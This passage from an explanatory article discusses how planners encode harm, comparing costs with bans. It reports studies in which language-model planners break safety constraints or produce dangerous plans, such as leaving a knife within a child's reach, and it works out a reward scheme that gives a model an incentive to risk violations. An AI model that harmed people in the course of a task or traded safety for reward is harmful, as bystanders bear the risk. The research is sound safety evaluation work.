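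Such explanations can hide the most basic error, which is leaving a harm out of the model. The 2022 system treats a bad fact as caused by the plan if the fact is true at the end and some action in the plan lists it as an effect. If the designer forgot to list the injury as an effect, the system will report that short-short is permissible because it causes nothing bad.

When the error is in how the model weighs harm, costs give a more useful explanation than a ban. Under a ban, the planner's reason for rejecting the first short corridor is `injured(patient1)`, which identifies the harm but is the same whether the corridor would have saved 7 minutes or 7 hours. With an injury cost of 8, the plan that uses the corridor totals 19 and the alternative totals 18. If the designer stores the injury cost separately, the planner can report that the corridor saves 7 and the injury adds 8, and anyone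 who finds that margin too thin can object to the number. If the file contains only a total of 10 for the corridor, the explanation cannot show that an injury is involved.

### Language models that plan

Some engineers now ask language models to write plans directly. A sound planner never breaks a constraint in its file, but a language model can, even when it has been given the constraint. In *SafeGen-LLM*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They wrote hard PDDL3 constraints for four domains (stacking blocks, ferrying cars, carrying objects and tightening nuts). A typical constraint fixes a safe order of actions, so these are stand-ins for harm, and none concerns an injured person.

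Fan and colleagues first trained small models on correct plans and then rewarded the models' own attempts according to an automatic checker. They tested the models on 50 problems per domain. After the first stage, up to 16% of an 8-billion-parameter model's plans in a domain broke a constraint. After the second, the highest figure was 4%, or two plans. A larger model trained only on PDDL3 broke constraints more often when it read problems in ordinary English (4.0% of plans) than when it read the same problems in PDDL3 (0.5%).

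Violation rates like these can mislead, because a plan that fails another check first may never count as unsafe. *SLoSa* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran 200 prompts from the same four domains and recorded only the first check that each plan failed. The recorded rate of safety violations was 0.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for Claude Sonnet 5, but 73.0% and 55.5% of their answers, respectively, had already failed because an action could not run. The test also did not let the models reason in writing before answering.

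Another experiment avoids this problem by counting only plans that ran and reached the goal. Xu and colleagues trained copies of one small model on three equally sized sets of example plans.

| Training examples | Plans that reached the goal | Share of those that broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No constraints | 17.5% | 80.0% |
| Constraints, half of which changed the plan | 56.0% | 5.4% |
| Constraints that always changed the plan | 59.5% | 0.8% |

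The 80% figure is high partly because Xu and colleagues kept only problems whose ordinary solution breaks the constraint. The second and third rows represent six unsafe plans and one unsafe plan, respectively, which is too few to tell the two training sets apart with much confidence, but the gap between those rows and the first is large enough to trust.

Both papers state harm as a constraint, but reinforcement learning turns it into a number. Xu and colleagues give a successful plan a reward of 1, a safe plan that misses the goal between −0.3 and −0.1, and an unsafe plan between −0.6 and −0.4. Every safe plan therefore scores higher than every unsafe one. When the outcome is uncertain, however, the average reward decides, so a high enough chance of success can outweigh the risk of a violation. At the midpoint of each range, an attempt that succeeds with probability *p* and is otherwise unsafe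 beats a certain safe failure when *p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) > −0.2, which means *p* > 0.2. Training on these rewards gives a model an incentive to risk a violation above that threshold.

Running the checker again before execution restores the ban. With up to three attempts per problem, one of Xu and colleagues' models produced an accepted plan for 77.5% of the prompts, and only accepted plans could run. However, the checker tests only the encoded constraints. On a real robot arm, 5 of 19 accepted plans failed because the arm placed blocks inaccurately or could not reach the stack.

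### Harms that the model has to infer

Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested planners on tasks that don't state the harm. In one task, a robot must put down a knife near a child. The robot can achieve the goal by leaving it on the table or shutting it in a drawer. The task description mentions the child, but only the checker can see the rule that makes the table dangerous. That rule raises a danger counter when the robot puts the knife where a child can reach it, and a plan is safe only if the counter is still zero at the end. The planner therefore has to guess a hard constraint that it isn't given.

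On 1,044 difficult tasks, Gemini 3 Pro Preview failed to produce a working plan only 0.4% of the time, but about 28% of its plans were dangerous. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting did best, though nearly one in five of its working plans was still dangerous. Zhang and colleagues ran these models in November 2025, so newer ones may do better. Among 18 openly available models, those that planned better were not much better at noticing unlisted harm. The share of working plans rose from 0.4% to 99.3%, broadly with model size, while the share that avoided the danger, whether or not the plan worked, stayed between 38% and 57%.

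The models did worst when the danger was to surrounding objects or the environment. Across the full set of 12,279 tasks, at least one of seven models produced an unsafe plan in 74.1% of the tasks with this kind of danger, compared with 65.2% of those that endangered people. Klassen and colleagues try to prevent such side effects on objects and the environment by protecting every fact.

A language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, also wrote the tasks, including the rules about what counts as danger. It worked from household planning problems, hospital injury records and a database of social norms, and could revise each task up to five times. Of 33,728 tasks, 46.0% failed an automated check. Human reviewers then rejected 32.6% of the rest, leaving a little more than a third of the original tasks. Reviewers rejected tasks that were impractical for a robot as well as tasks with faulty danger rules, so 32.6%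 is not an error rate for the rules alone. Still, the rejections show that people can find faults in a harm model that passed every automated test.

The automated check, which required a planner to find one plan that triggers the danger and another that avoids it, is also useful for models that people write by hand. For the courier, the designer can run the planner with and without the ban on injuries. If both runs return short-short at a cost of 4, the ban has not changed the plan, and the designer has a reason to look for the missing `injured` effect. The check only works if somebody has written the ban, so it would still miss the contaminated supplies in the sterile store.
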